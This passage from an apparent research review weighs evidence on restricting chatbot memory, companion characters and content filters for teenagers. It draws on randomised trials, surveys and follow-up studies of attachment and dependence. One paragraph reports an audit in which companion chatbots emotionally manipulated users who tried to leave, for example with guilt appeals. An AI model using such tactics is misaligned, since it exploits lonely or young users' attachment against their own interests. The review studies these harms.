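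Memory could also protect someone whose distress builds slowly. A boy might mention one day that he can't sleep, a week later that he has left the football team, and the following week that he doesn't see the point of revising. None of these remarks is alarming by itself. A model that receives only the last might offer study tips, while one that receives all three could ask whether something is wrong.

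A company could use a separate safety system to look for warning signs across a teenager's chats without giving the chatbot itself a memory of them. This would preserve most of the protection and remove the sense of a shared past, but the company would still have to keep and analyse intimate conversations. A chatbot that does remember may still respond badly, as Common Sense Media's test of Meta AI's memory showed. Reminding someone with an eating disorder of extreme weight loss could make things worse.

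A chatbot's forgetting may itself hurt users. Some of the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues analysed came from users upset that a character kept forgetting them despite reminders. The harm may depend largely on timing. A teenager whose chatbot has never had memory loses nothing when it starts afresh each time. But if a parent turns memory off after six months, or a company moves an existing account into a teenage tier that lacks it, the teenager may feel as if a friend no longer recognises her. Leaving memory off from the beginning would avoid most of this harm.

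There are also options between full memory and none. Some of the users Guo and colleagues interviewed wanted to inspect, correct or delete what a companion had stored, and one wanted it to ask before using a memory. Another said a companion asked "are you okay?" while she was happily singing karaoke, two days after she had been in a low mood. The researchers wrote instructions telling a model to check whether a memory is still true, whether the user has allowed its use, and whether there is a good reason to mention it now. Across 400 pairs of replies, two AI judges preferred the replies written with these instructions by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points.

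Those judges rated whether the replies suited the situation, and no users rated them. Better use of memory might not reduce dependence, because a companion that never brings up the wrong thing could be easier to become attached to than a clumsy one.

### The privacy argument

Besides attachment, another reason to limit memory is privacy. Teenagers tell chatbots sensitive things, and many teenagers cannot judge what a company might later do with the information. A company that keeps less of it has less to misuse or leak. Prinstein argues that most adolescents can't give meaningful consent to a company recording and analysing their fears and secrets to build a lasting profile of them. He wants strong privacy protections by default, with data shared only if the teenager knowingly opts in.

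The privacy argument does not rely on any of the five steps of the dependence argument. A boy who asks one question about his sexuality and never returns is not attached to the chatbot, but he may not want the company to keep the question. Privacy laws already limit what companies may do with children's data, whether or not the child is emotionally attached.

The arguments about dependence and privacy call for different remedies. Turning off memory is meant to reduce dependence, but it does little for a teenager's privacy if the company keeps her old chats. Storing memories only on her phone, under her control, would protect her privacy much better, but the chatbot could still bring up what she had told it, so the risk of dependence would remain. A company that says it limits memory to protect minors should therefore say which of these harms it is trying to prevent.

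The claim about consent is the weak point. If teenagers reason about as well as adults by 16, a 17-year-old may understand a privacy policy as well as her parents do, and many adults never read one. The solution may be for companies to keep less data about everyone. Younger teenagers still have a stronger claim to protection, because they understand less about what may happen to their information and will live with the consequences for longer.

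### The argument about companion modes

The case against companion characters has fewer steps:

1. A chatbot that presents itself as a friend or partner encourages users to treat it as a person.
2. Minors are especially likely to trust such a character and to take its simulated feelings for real ones.
3. The character then competes with the friendships in which they would learn to deal with other people.
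4. Removing such characters reduces both effects.

Kim and colleagues' experiment supports step 1 for young people. They showed 284 Americans aged 11 to 15 two chatbot conversations about a problem at school. Participants felt closer to a chatbot that said things like "I've got your back" than to one that pointed out that AI has no feelings, and rated it as more human-like. Participants only read another student's conversations and didn't talk to either chatbot, so their ratings reflect first impressions rather than attachment.

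For step 2, *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes the APA's warning that adolescents may struggle to tell a chatbot's simulated empathy from human understanding. *AI Chatbots* (2026), from the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, supports step 3. It tells parents that AI companions are not safe for children, that frequent use can keep children from learning social skills at the right age, and that some companions introduce romantic or sexual topics. It mentions memory only as something that makes companions more engaging and personal, and it advises restricting the companions themselves.

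The argument for restricting companion modes is more direct than the one about memory, because companion modes are designed to invite users to form a relationship. The argument would fail if teenagers who used companion characters were no more likely to withdraw from friends than similar teenagers who used an ordinary assistant. Some teenagers use characters to rehearse difficult conversations, which helps them socially if they then have those conversations with people. A ban also takes away a source of comfort, which matters most to teenagers who have few other sources.

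### The argument about content filters

The case for filters applies even to users who have no relationship with a chatbot, because a single reply that describes a method of self-harm or encourages extreme dieting could hurt a first-time user. Minors may be more likely to act on such a reply, given the differences in risk perception and impulse control that OpenAI cites. A filter protects minors if it blocks enough of these replies without blocking much that is useful.

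The case for these restrictions would fail if filters rarely worked, or if teenagers easily found the same material elsewhere. It would also be much weaker if filters often blocked helpful answers. A girl who asks how to support a friend who has stopped eating needs an answer, but a filter triggered by the topic alone might block it. Tests of these filters therefore need to count wrongly blocked questions as well as harmful replies.

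Ambrose (2026) argues against laws that impose content restrictions, time limits or bans on all minors in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank. Ambrose prefers safeguards aimed at documented harms, such as rules for conversations about suicide, and parental controls, because families differ. But parental controls do little for teenagers whose parents never set them up, so it seems unwise to rely on parents to restrict the most dangerous content.

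### Children's rights and the cut-off at 18

Minors are entitled to more than protection. *Observational research with adolescents* summarises two relevant articles of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Article 5 ties parents' responsibilities to the child's "evolving capacities", and Article 12 says that a child's views should carry weight according to age and maturity. In 2021 the UN committee that monitors the convention issued General Comment 25, which applies these rights to the digital world. It says that any limits that filters and other safety measures place on children's freedom of expression, including their freedom to seek information, should be lawful, necessary and proportionate.

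The right to information weighs most against broad filters and minimum ages, since these can cut a teenager off from answers. It weighs less against limits on memory, because a chatbot can still answer her questions without using earlier conversations. The right to participate is a stronger objection to how ChatGPT limits memory, because a linked parent has the same control whether the teenager is 13 or 17. A policy closer to Article 12 would give the older teenager more say.

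Eighteen is also a crude boundary. In its advisory, the APA defines adolescence as ages 10 to 25 and says that age is "not a foolproof marker for maturity", according to UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel in report calling for guardrails* (2025). The results from Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues don't suggest a sudden change at 18, and most of the improvement they found came before 15. If impulse control is the reason for a restriction, a 13-year-old needs the restriction far more than a 17-year-old, who may need it only slightly more than a 19-year-old.

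Everyone can understand a fixed age, and a company that tried to judge each user's maturity would have to collect much more personal information. Any other single age would produce similar errors, but companies could reduce them by dividing the teenage tier, for instance at 16, and lifting restrictions in stages. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *CHOP researchers emphasize benefits and risks* describes a review in *Pediatrics* that considers how the benefits and risks of AI may differ between age groups. A graded system would need this kind of evidence.

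### Changing the design for everyone

Some harms come from designs that are hard to justify at any age. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2026) says that most digital platforms aim to increase engagement and profit, and calls for system-wide changes. De Freitas cites an audit of five large companion services, all of which emotionally manipulated people who tried to leave, such as by making them feel guilty for neglecting the companion. He thinks attachment can be beneficial, and would keep the empathy and availability but remove the guilt appeals and abrupt changes in personality.

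A rule against guilt appeals for all users would also protect lonely adults and teenagers whom a service wrongly treats as adults. It needs no age check, and users would lose very little. It might also make chatbot memory safer. De Freitas predicts that guilt appeals will work better on people who are more attached, including those whose attachment has grown through personalisation. If he is right, some of the danger of memory comes from how the chatbot uses that attachment, and a company could remove that danger without removing the chatbot's memory.

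Other features are harder to change for everyone because many adults want a chatbot that remembers their work or their health, and some want romantic roleplay. Removing these features for all users to protect minors would take a lot away from adults. An age tier makes more sense for them, provided that the feature does more harm to minors and the service can tell which users are minors.

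## Randomised experiments on memory and companionship

Comparing teenagers who use persistent memory with teenagers who don't cannot show whether memory makes them dependent. Lonely teenagers may be more likely to choose a chatbot with memory, or to leave its memory on. If they are also more likely to become dependent on any chatbot, memory will look harmful even if it has no effect.

Suppose that 100 of 200 teenagers are lonely, and that 30% of the lonely ones and 5% of the others become dependent whatever the chatbot's settings. If 80 of the lonely teenagers and 40 of the others have memory on, 26 of the 120 with memory become dependent (22%), compared with 9 of the 80 without it (11%). Memory seems to double the risk although it has no effect. If a coin toss decides who gets memory, each group will have about 50 lonely teenagers, and about 17.5% of each group will become dependent.

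Random assignment removes this distortion, but only for the thing researchers assign. An experiment that gives some people a companion app and others a crossword tests the whole app, including its memory, its tone and its cartoon face. To measure the effect of memory, researchers have to switch it on and off and keep everything else the same.

### Four weeks with and without memory

The closest test of the claim about memory is an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, who randomly assigned adults to a chatbot with or without memory. They enrolled 2,028 people, representative of the UK's adult population, and asked them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of those who took part in the conversations, 999 had a chatbot with memory and 997 had one without. The researchers also randomly assigned how warm the chatbot was and whether people discussed their personal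 wellbeing or debated UK policy.

The memory worked much as it does in consumer products. After each conversation, a second model summarised facts about the user, the user's preferences and emotions, the advice the chatbot had given, and anything it had said about itself. From the second day, the software added these summaries to the chatbot's system prompt, with an instruction to use them. It also combined each week's summaries into a longer-term one. For the other group, the chatbot started each day with no memory of previous days.

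When asked whether the AI seemed to remember their previous conversations, people whose AI had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 for people whose AI did not. So if memory had little effect on attachment, it was not because people failed to notice it.

Memory didn't make the chatbot more likeable, engaging or helpful. It also had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health after the four weeks. To assess attachment, Kirk and colleagues measured how sad people felt when the week's conversations ended, how understood they felt, how much they relied on the chatbot, and how comfortable they were sharing personal thoughts. They plot the effect of memory on each measure but don't discuss the measures one by one. They conclude that memory improved some markers of the relationship but mostly had no effect.

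The experiment makes a large average effect of memory on adults' attachment over four weeks unlikely, but a small one remains possible. For the effect of personal topics on feeling understood, Kirk and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval from 1.24 to 5.81 points, or about 2.3 points either side of the estimate. The experiment split participants as evenly by memory as by topic, so its estimates for memory should be about as precise. It would therefore usually have detected an effect of more than three or four points on a 100-point scale, but could easily have missed an effect of one or two.

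Memory slightly changed how people saw the chatbot. On a scale from "more like a tool" to "more like a friend", people whose chatbot had memory placed it 2.98 points closer to the friend end. They also rated AI assistants in general 4.53 points higher on seeming conscious. These results give some support to the idea that being remembered makes a chatbot feel more like a partner. But this shift towards seeing it as a friend didn't lead to a clear rise in attachment, which the argument for restricting memory depends on.

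Akbulut and colleagues' shorter trial, in which memory brought no greater closeness, points the same way.

Two features of the design may have hidden a larger effect. Half of the participants spent the month debating policy, and a chatbot's memory probably matters less in a conversation about tax than in one about a divorce. If memory raised end-of-week sadness by four points among people who discussed personal problems and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be two points, which the experiment could have missed. The statistical models that Kirk and colleagues set out allow the effect of memory to vary with the chatbot's warmth and, for repeated measures, with time, but not with the topic.

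The other feature is the fixed timetable. Everyone was supposed to chat once every weekday, so memory could hardly affect how often people came back. But a chatbot that remembers to ask how a job interview went might do harm by bringing someone back five times a day. An experiment that lets people choose when to chat would test that better.

One possible explanation for the weak effect is that a warm style may give people part of the feeling of being known, even when the chatbot has no memory. Among participants whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version thought it remembered much more than those with a cold version did (a difference of 13.2 points). If the same is true of teenagers, turning off memory in a chatbot that keeps its warm style would remove less of that feeling than a parent might expect.

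### Warmth and personal topics

The warm style had clearer effects. To vary it, Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a direction inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a vector v that pushes these activations towards a relational style. They then changed each activation h to

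h + λv

where λ sets the dose. They used five values of λ, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). Because the change is inside the model, users could not easily undo it by asking the chatbot to behave differently, as they might if the warmth came only from written instructions.

The table compares the effects of style and topic on the four measures of attachment, in points out of 100. The style column compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones.

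| Measure of attachment | Warm instead of cold style | Personal topics instead of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.04 | +1.90 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | +6.66 |

The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's style did. In the first week, people who discussed their own lives scored 7.21 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, and by the fourth week the gap had grown to 10.06 points. A company could reduce this reliance by steering teenagers away from personal subjects, but it would then turn away some who have nobody else to ask.

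Attachment was highest at the moderate warmth setting, λ = 0.5, and lower at λ = 1, perhaps because people found the most effusive replies off-putting. A company that made a gushing chatbot more moderately friendly might therefore increase users' attachment to it. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model fell at about λ = 0.28, already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

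The researchers also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with addiction. They fitted a trend line to each person's ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and another to the person's sadness when conversations ended. Anyone whose liking fell while their sadness rose had what the paper calls a dependency profile. This was more common with a warm chatbot, and Kirk and colleagues express the difference as a number needed to harm:

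number needed to harm = 1 / (share with the profile in the warm group − share in the cold group)

One more person developed the profile for roughly every 20 people who had a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, a difference of about five percentage points.

This profile is much milder than emotional dependence. Someone could fit it by becoming slightly more bored with the chatbot and slightly sadder each Friday, even if they never tried to cut down and still saw their friends. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and some may have been sorry that the study was ending.

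Participants' behaviour gives some evidence that the attachment they reported on the questionnaire was more than politeness. At the end, the researchers told them that the servers would shut down and let them leave at once or stay to say goodbye. Their pay was the same either way, and 44% stayed. In a separate study with only one chatbot session, 28% stayed. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so repeated contact may not explain the whole difference.

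After a month, people who used a warm chatbot had about the same emotional and social health as people who used a cold one. Those who discussed personal problems had slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.09 standard deviations. But the personal group was no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the personal conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have used better.

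For adults, the evidence is stronger for limiting a warm style than for limiting memory. OpenAI's rules against using romantic language or encouraging dependence concern style, which had the clearer effect. However, Kirk and colleagues tested friendliness rather than romance.

### A forgetful stranger or a familiar companion

The two-day experiment by Cox and colleagues compared a forgetful "stranger" with a "companion" that promised to remember. On the second day, the companion group could also see the previous conversation above the new one. The chatbot followed a script and asked both groups the same questions. Conversations typically lasted three or four minutes.

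When the chatbot asked about loneliness on the first day, people rated their comfort with opening up at 5.9 out of 7 with the stranger and 5.2 with the companion. Some said they felt less judged by a chatbot that would not remember, and one compared the experience to keeping a journal. A participant in the companion group suspected the chatbot was being friendly in order to collect information.

By contrast, people who talked about hobbies first had a stronger wish to continue after that conversation if they had met the companion (5.5 out of 7) than if they had met the stranger (4.4). The gap was about as large the next day, when they talked about loneliness. This order may be closer to how a teenager gets to know a chatbot, starting with something easy such as music or homework. The result is therefore a small piece of evidence that a chatbot that presents itself as a lasting companion encourages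 people to return.

The experiment is weak evidence about memory, though. The gap was already there on the first day, when the companion had nothing to remember, so the introduction must have caused it. The experiment also changed several things at once. The companion promised to get to know people and said that sharing would bring them closer, while the stranger promised to be free of judgement. A company could remove the promise of a relationship and keep the memory, or do the reverse.

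Each combination of chatbot and topic order had only about 32 people, and the researchers made many comparisons, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Cox and colleagues measured how comfortable people felt and how much they wrote, but not how personal their answers were. People did not write significantly more with the stranger chatbot or describe themselves as more honest.

The experiment happens to illustrate the difference between a chatbot that forgets and a company that keeps no data. The researchers' software stored what people told the "stranger", although nobody on the team read it. Like those participants, a teenager who turns off memory could wrongly assume that no record of her conversation exists.

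### A companion compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested a complete companion product. They randomly assigned 183 adults, aged 18 to 72, to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent screenshots as proof. The 155 who finished filled in questionnaires on the first day and at the end of each week.

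The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure that includes satisfaction with friendships and a sense of belonging. But the Replika group reported a greater wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one week and after two. On a five-point scale, their average after the first week was 1.95, compared with 1.46 for the word-game group. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. The questions were about what people wanted at that moment, so the result could mean that Replika made them keener to see friends or that it left them wanting more company than it gave.

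Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had kept using Replika or playing the word games without pay. Of the 65 people in each group who answered, 14 had continued with Replika (22%) and 40 with the word games (62%). Only six were still using Replika at the time of the survey. This is one of the more useful results on dependence because participants were free to stop using Replika and most did.

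The comparison with Wordle shouldn't reassure us too much. Wordle offers one new puzzle a day and easily becomes a habit itself. Many people would also see nothing wrong with an adult playing it every morning for years, so the number of people who carried on doesn't show how many were dependent. The six who still used Replika matter more than the average, but the survey did not establish whether any of them had struggled to stop or had seen less of their friends.

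The instructions may also have weakened any bond. The researchers asked people not to tell Replika anything sensitive or identifiable, which was a sensible precaution but discouraged the disclosure that is supposed to build attachment. A teenager who talks to a companion about a breakup is using it very differently from the people in this study.

Some people did report that Replika had affected their relationships with family and friends. They tended to see it as more human-like, and most thought the effect was good. But their social health scores were no different from those of people who saw Replika as a machine. Guingrich and Graziano also compared 31 more vulnerable users, who were lonelier or had more mental health problems, with 47 others. They found no significant difference in how much effect the two groups reported, though groups of that size would reveal only a large one.

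### Time spent with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues' four-week study is often cited as evidence that heavy chatbot use is harmful. Like Kirk and colleagues, they assigned people to conditions at random. Participants used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and had personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with ChatGPT. The study did not vary memory.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and spent slightly less time with others. As Guingrich and Graziano point out, the study had no group that went without the chatbot, so both changes might have happened anyway. People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, though all these relationships were small.

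Although the study was randomised, its result about time is a correlation, because the researchers asked for at least five minutes a day and people decided whether to do more. Someone having a bad month may have stayed longer because she was already lonely. The same problem applies to the 200 teenagers, who chose their own memory setting.

Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week trial of 149 adults by Chandra and colleagues. The researchers encouraged 89 of them to talk to a chatbot about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while the others used the internet and AI as usual. The first group became more attached to their chatbots but not more dependent on them. This is a reason not to treat a rise in attachment as proof of a rise in dependence, at least in adults.

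### Young people's reactions to a warm style

The experiment by Kim and colleagues did include minors. The 284 young people and a parent of each read the same two conversations, in random order. In both, a student's group had ignored her ideas for a project. In one, a relational chatbot told her that it was "always here to listen". In the other, the chatbot said that AI has no feelings. It was also kind, but referred to research and to what many students experience.

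Every participant read both conversations, so the experiment compares each young person's ratings of the two chatbots. On a five-point scale, they rated their emotional closeness to the relational chatbot at 3.62 on average, compared with 2.83 for the other chatbot. They also rated the relational chatbot as more human-like, at 4.03 compared with 3.30. The difference in trust was smaller, at 3.95 for the relational chatbot and 3.64 for the other.

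Kim and colleagues report that young people found the two chatbots similarly helpful, though the average ratings were 4.29 for the relational chatbot and 3.88 for the other, a wider gap than the one for trust. If the two are similarly helpful, a company could make its chatbot less like a friend without making its advice seem worse. But some young people may find plainer advice less useful, and a few might not come back for it.

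The young people chose the relational chatbot more often than the one that was open about being an AI, which parents were more likely than their children to choose. The young people who preferred the relational chatbot had, on average, poorer relationships with family and friends and more stress and anxiety. The researchers did not vary these traits experimentally, so this is only a correlation. Still, it suggests that the minors who most want a warm chatbot may have the fewest people to turn to. They might be at greater risk of dependence, but they would also lose the most comfort if a company removed the warmth.

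The two conversations differed in more than style. In the relational one, the student thanks the chatbot and decides to speak to her group, while in the other she worries that the group will find her annoying. Readers may have taken her gratitude as a sign that the relational chatbot was better company.

Neither chatbot mentions an earlier conversation, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of memory. It also measures a reaction to a single exchange of fewer than 200 words. Kirk and colleagues' participants found the warm chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold one at their first session but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Young people might also tire of a warm chatbot, but we can't learn whether they would from a test that lasts a few minutes.

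### What these trials leave open for minors

None of these experiments switched memory on and off for minors. The best evidence on memory comes from adults, and the evidence from minors is about style. Memory had little effect on adults, but we can conclude from this that it is harmless to a 14-year-old only if we assume that teenagers respond to it in much the same way, and the argument for age tiers depends on their responding differently.

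To justify restricting memory only for minors, researchers would need to show that it affects minors more than it affects adults. They would need to include both groups in the same trial and compare the effect of memory in each. Detecting a difference between the effects in two equally sized age groups takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

Four weeks is also short for a test of memory. By the end of the trial, Kirk and colleagues' chatbot could draw on about 20 brief conversations. A teenager who has used ChatGPT for a year may have told it about two schools, several friendships and her parents' separation. If attachment grows with the amount a chatbot remembers, memory would have much stronger effects after a year than after a month.

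We can also learn little about compulsive use from these trials. Ten minutes a day leaves plenty of time for friends and other activities, and paid participants have a reason to keep chatting even if they don't need the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano paid at least $110 for completing the study, with weekly bonuses for chatting or playing on more days. Payment can also make loss of interest harder to detect, because people who would have deleted the app after three days keep using it.

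Rare harms are even harder to detect. If a companion seriously harmed one user in 100, there would be a 46% chance that none of the 78 people who finished the trial with Replika would be harmed. Researchers also monitor their participants in ways that companies may not. Kirk and colleagues did so throughout their study, and note that vulnerable users could still be seriously harmed outside a study of the general population.

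The trials compare people who had memory from the beginning with people who never had it, so they don't show what happens when a parent turns it off later. To find out, researchers would have to let people build a history with a chatbot and then remove its memory for a randomly chosen half of them.

A company could run a better trial on its own service. It could randomly turn memory on or off for new teenage accounts. Some months later, with consent from the teenagers and their parents, it could ask whether they had tried to cut down on using the chatbot and how often they saw their friends. The trial need not expose anyone to an unfamiliar risk, since ChatGPT already leaves saved memories on by default for many teenagers and Google has withheld Gemini's saved information feature from them.

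The trial would need about 3,800 teenagers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the share who become dependent from 2% without chatbot memory to 3% with it. That is nearly four times the size of Kirk and colleagues' groups, but very small for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

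## Surveys, follow-up studies and teenagers' own accounts

Surveys, follow-up studies and online posts, unlike the trials, describe people who chose a chatbot themselves, some of whom have used it for more than a year. Their use is closer to the kind that worries parents, but without random assignment it is much harder to tell what caused what.

### How many young people use chatbots as companions

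Estimates of chatbot use among American teenagers range from 12% to about three-quarters, mainly because surveys count different things. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey which found that roughly three-quarters had used an AI companion and more than half did so at least a few times a month. The Pew Research Center's 12% covers only those who had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also cites a figure of 16% for casual conversation.

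These surveys may be counting different teenagers, and neither figure measures emotional dependence. A teenager who once chatted to a pirate character for fun has used a companion without looking for emotional support, while one who tells ChatGPT about a quarrel has looked for support but may not think of ChatGPT as a companion.

Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Gault also describes the 33% as people who said they had an AI companion. That suggests a continuing relationship, whereas using AI "as a companion" could mean doing so only once. The 33% also includes many adults.

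Almost half of the Australians who used AI as a companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles. In most countries, the most common rating was medium.

Other surveys give similar figures once we allow for their wording. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reports that more than a third of adolescents and young adults in 11 countries told Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, that they had an AI companion. In the UK, Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025) found that four in five people aged 18 to 24 had interacted with an AI companion, but only about half of them, or roughly 40% of the age group, were regular users.

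Many children start using chatbots before they are old enough for most services. Common Sense Media's newest survey found that nearly half of those aged 9 to 12 had used a "chatbot or companion", and nearly three-quarters had by age 13 (Chatterjee, 2026, *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*). That wording covers homework help as well as companionship, so we can't compare these figures with Gallup's 33%. They suggest that a minimum age of 13 keeps out far fewer children than intended, though some of these children may have used a version that a parent or school had approved.

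The wording matters just as much for adults. Nguyen and colleagues cite 4% as the share of American adults who use chatbots for companionship, but the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social and emotional interactions with AI. A third of that group, or about 9% of adult internet users, consider the AI a friend.

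Adults and teenagers are about equally likely to use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Nguyen and colleagues cite figures of 10% for adults and 12% for teenagers. So the case for a separate teenage version can't rest on teenagers turning to chatbots for support much more often than adults do.

### Whether loneliness comes first

In Gallup's survey, people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. The researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI companionship affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both. For instance, moving to a new town might make a teenager lonely and also leave them more free time to chat with AI.

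There is some reason to think loneliness often comes first. Six in ten of the young people said they often or always scroll through online content when they feel lonely. If lonely teenagers reach for their phones, some will probably open a chatbot. The chatbot could still make them lonelier.

Most young people who use AI as a companion also have at least one close friend. About 93% of the whole sample had a strong in-person friendship, and 33% used AI as a companion. Even if the roughly 7% without such a friendship were all companion users, the remaining 26 percentage points, or nearly four in five companion users, would have one. Having one good friend doesn't rule out that a chatbot has displaced others.

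### Ten conversations with a chatbot that remembers

Researchers can find out which comes first by questioning the same people repeatedly. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida and colleagues followed 24 university students who talked to a voice chatbot in ten daily sessions of about five minutes. The software searched earlier conversations for relevant details and opened each session by mentioning something from the last one.

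After each session, the students rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. The ratings covered how familiar it felt, how well it remembered them, how comfortable they were discussing personal matters, how natural the conversation was and how much they enjoyed it. The researchers then tested whether each rating predicted the others at the next session. For memory and disclosure, they fitted a model of this form:

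Dₜ₊₁ = α + βMₜ + ρDₜ + γt

Here D is comfort with disclosure, M is how well the chatbot seemed to remember, t is the session number and α is the student's usual level of comfort. The equation includes ρDₜ because a student who feels comfortable today will probably feel comfortable tomorrow, whatever the chatbot remembers. β is how much M adds to the prediction.

Sumida and colleagues found that when a student rated the chatbot's memory one point higher, her comfort with disclosure at the next session was about a sixth of a point higher than their statistical model would otherwise predict (β = 0.165). This fits the idea that people tell more to a chatbot that remembers them.

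However, students' familiarity with the chatbot, enjoyment of it and comfort with disclosure also each predicted a higher rating of its memory at the next session, with estimates of 0.290, 0.343 and 0.268. Every student's chatbot had the same memory system, so these ratings probably reflect the students' feelings as well as what the software recalled.

The way the questionnaire measured memory may explain part of this. It averaged two items, one about remembering past conversations and one about whether the chatbot "understands me". A student could feel understood after a good conversation in which the chatbot recalled nothing. A survey that finds more attachment among people who say their chatbot remembers them well would have the same problem.

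Comfort with disclosure rose by about 0.7 points over the ten sessions, but no group had a chatbot without memory, and comfort might have risen anyway as students got used to the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues did include a chatbot without memory in their experiment, and they found little effect of memory on attachment.

One student's chatbot forgot the name of the student's cat and asked the same questions again. "After that I switched to treating it more ...", the student said. A parent who turns off memory might hope for roughly this result, but this was a single student, and the relationship was only days old.

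### A year on Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. All were adults living in the United States, aged 18 to 90 (median 27) in the first survey and 18 to 66 (median 26) in the second.

These people used chatbots much more than the trial participants did. Half had been on Character.AI for more than a year when the study began. Their average answer about daily use fell between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes", compared with about five minutes a day in Fang and colleagues' experiment.

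The study lost 62.9% of its participants, mostly because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. But heavier users were also less likely to return, with the odds about 37% lower for each standard deviation increase in intensity of use. The study may therefore have lost many of the people most likely to be dependent. Zhang and colleagues corrected statistically for dropout, but they acknowledge that the correction can't remove bias from things they didn't measure.

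The researchers measured chatbot use in three ways. The first, intensity, combined time spent using chatbots with answers to questions such as whether users would be sorry to lose them, so it covers both frequent use and attachment. The other two were whether users described their chatbots as companions and how willing they were to disclose personal things. Wellbeing was the average of six items, including loneliness and satisfaction with life.

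The table gives the main estimates in standard deviations. Estimates in the first two columns are adjusted for wellbeing at the start, and those in the first column are also adjusted for later use.

| Measure of use | Use at the start and wellbeing a year later | Use a year later and wellbeing at that time | Use a year later and time with people at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.08 | −0.17 |
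| Companionship, in users' own words | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.06 | −0.14 |
| Willingness to disclose | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.07 (not significant) | −0.15 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained companionship predicts lower wellbeing. They reach this conclusion by joining two links. People whose use was one standard deviation more intense at the start used chatbots more intensely a year later, by 0.42 standard deviations. More intense use at that point went with lower wellbeing, by 0.08. Multiplying the two gives the indirect association:

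0.42 × (−0.08) ≈ −0.03

This number is very small, and it is weaker evidence about cause than a year-long study might suggest. Only the first link spans the year, while the second compares answers from the same survey. Someone whose relationship ended the week before might feel terrible and also talk to a character every night. The model adjusts for how she felt a year earlier, but not for the breakup.

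The researchers argue that chatbots lower wellbeing by taking time away from other people. Heavier users spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others felt worse. But the researchers asked about this time only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell after chatbot use rose. Someone who starts working from home, for example, may see fewer people and turn to a chatbot as a result.

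Zhang and colleagues checked their result by simulating how much people might have used chatbots between the two surveys. The association with wellbeing stayed negative, but it weakened as the simulated figure moved closer to use at the start. We would expect this pattern if recent use does the most harm, but also if people use chatbots more when they already feel bad.

The study is also relevant to the argument that disclosure builds attachment. People who were more willing to disclose at the start did not use chatbots significantly more intensely, or more for companionship, a year later. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, though, earlier disclosure predicted more companionship use on one of two measures. Initial intensity of use was a much better predictor than disclosure. People who used chatbots more intensely at the start later disclosed more, used them more for companionship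 and were more likely to keep using them.

About a quarter of those who returned, 108 people, had stopped using chatbots by then, so lasting use is common among established adult users but not inevitable. The study did not compare people whose chatbots had memory with people whose chatbots did not, and its participants were old enough to use Character.AI without the limits that now apply to teenagers.

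### Reliance in real conversations

Questionnaires depend on what people notice about themselves and are willing to admit. Nguyen and colleagues instead analysed 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They looked for signs of harm and, separately, for behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, their term for reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or weakens the user's independence.

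At least one sign of reliance appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, though in only 9.8% of the users' messages. Signs of harm appeared in 10.5% of the conversations. A company that intervened at a single sign of reliance would therefore intervene in about six times as many conversations as showed signs of harm. The researchers recommend responding to patterns that recur and combine, which would require a company to look across conversations.

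The true rate of harm could be higher. A transcript will not show that a user has stopped calling her friends unless she tells the chatbot. Also, only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to share their data, and those with the most painful conversations may have been the least willing.

### Reddit posts that appear to come from teenagers

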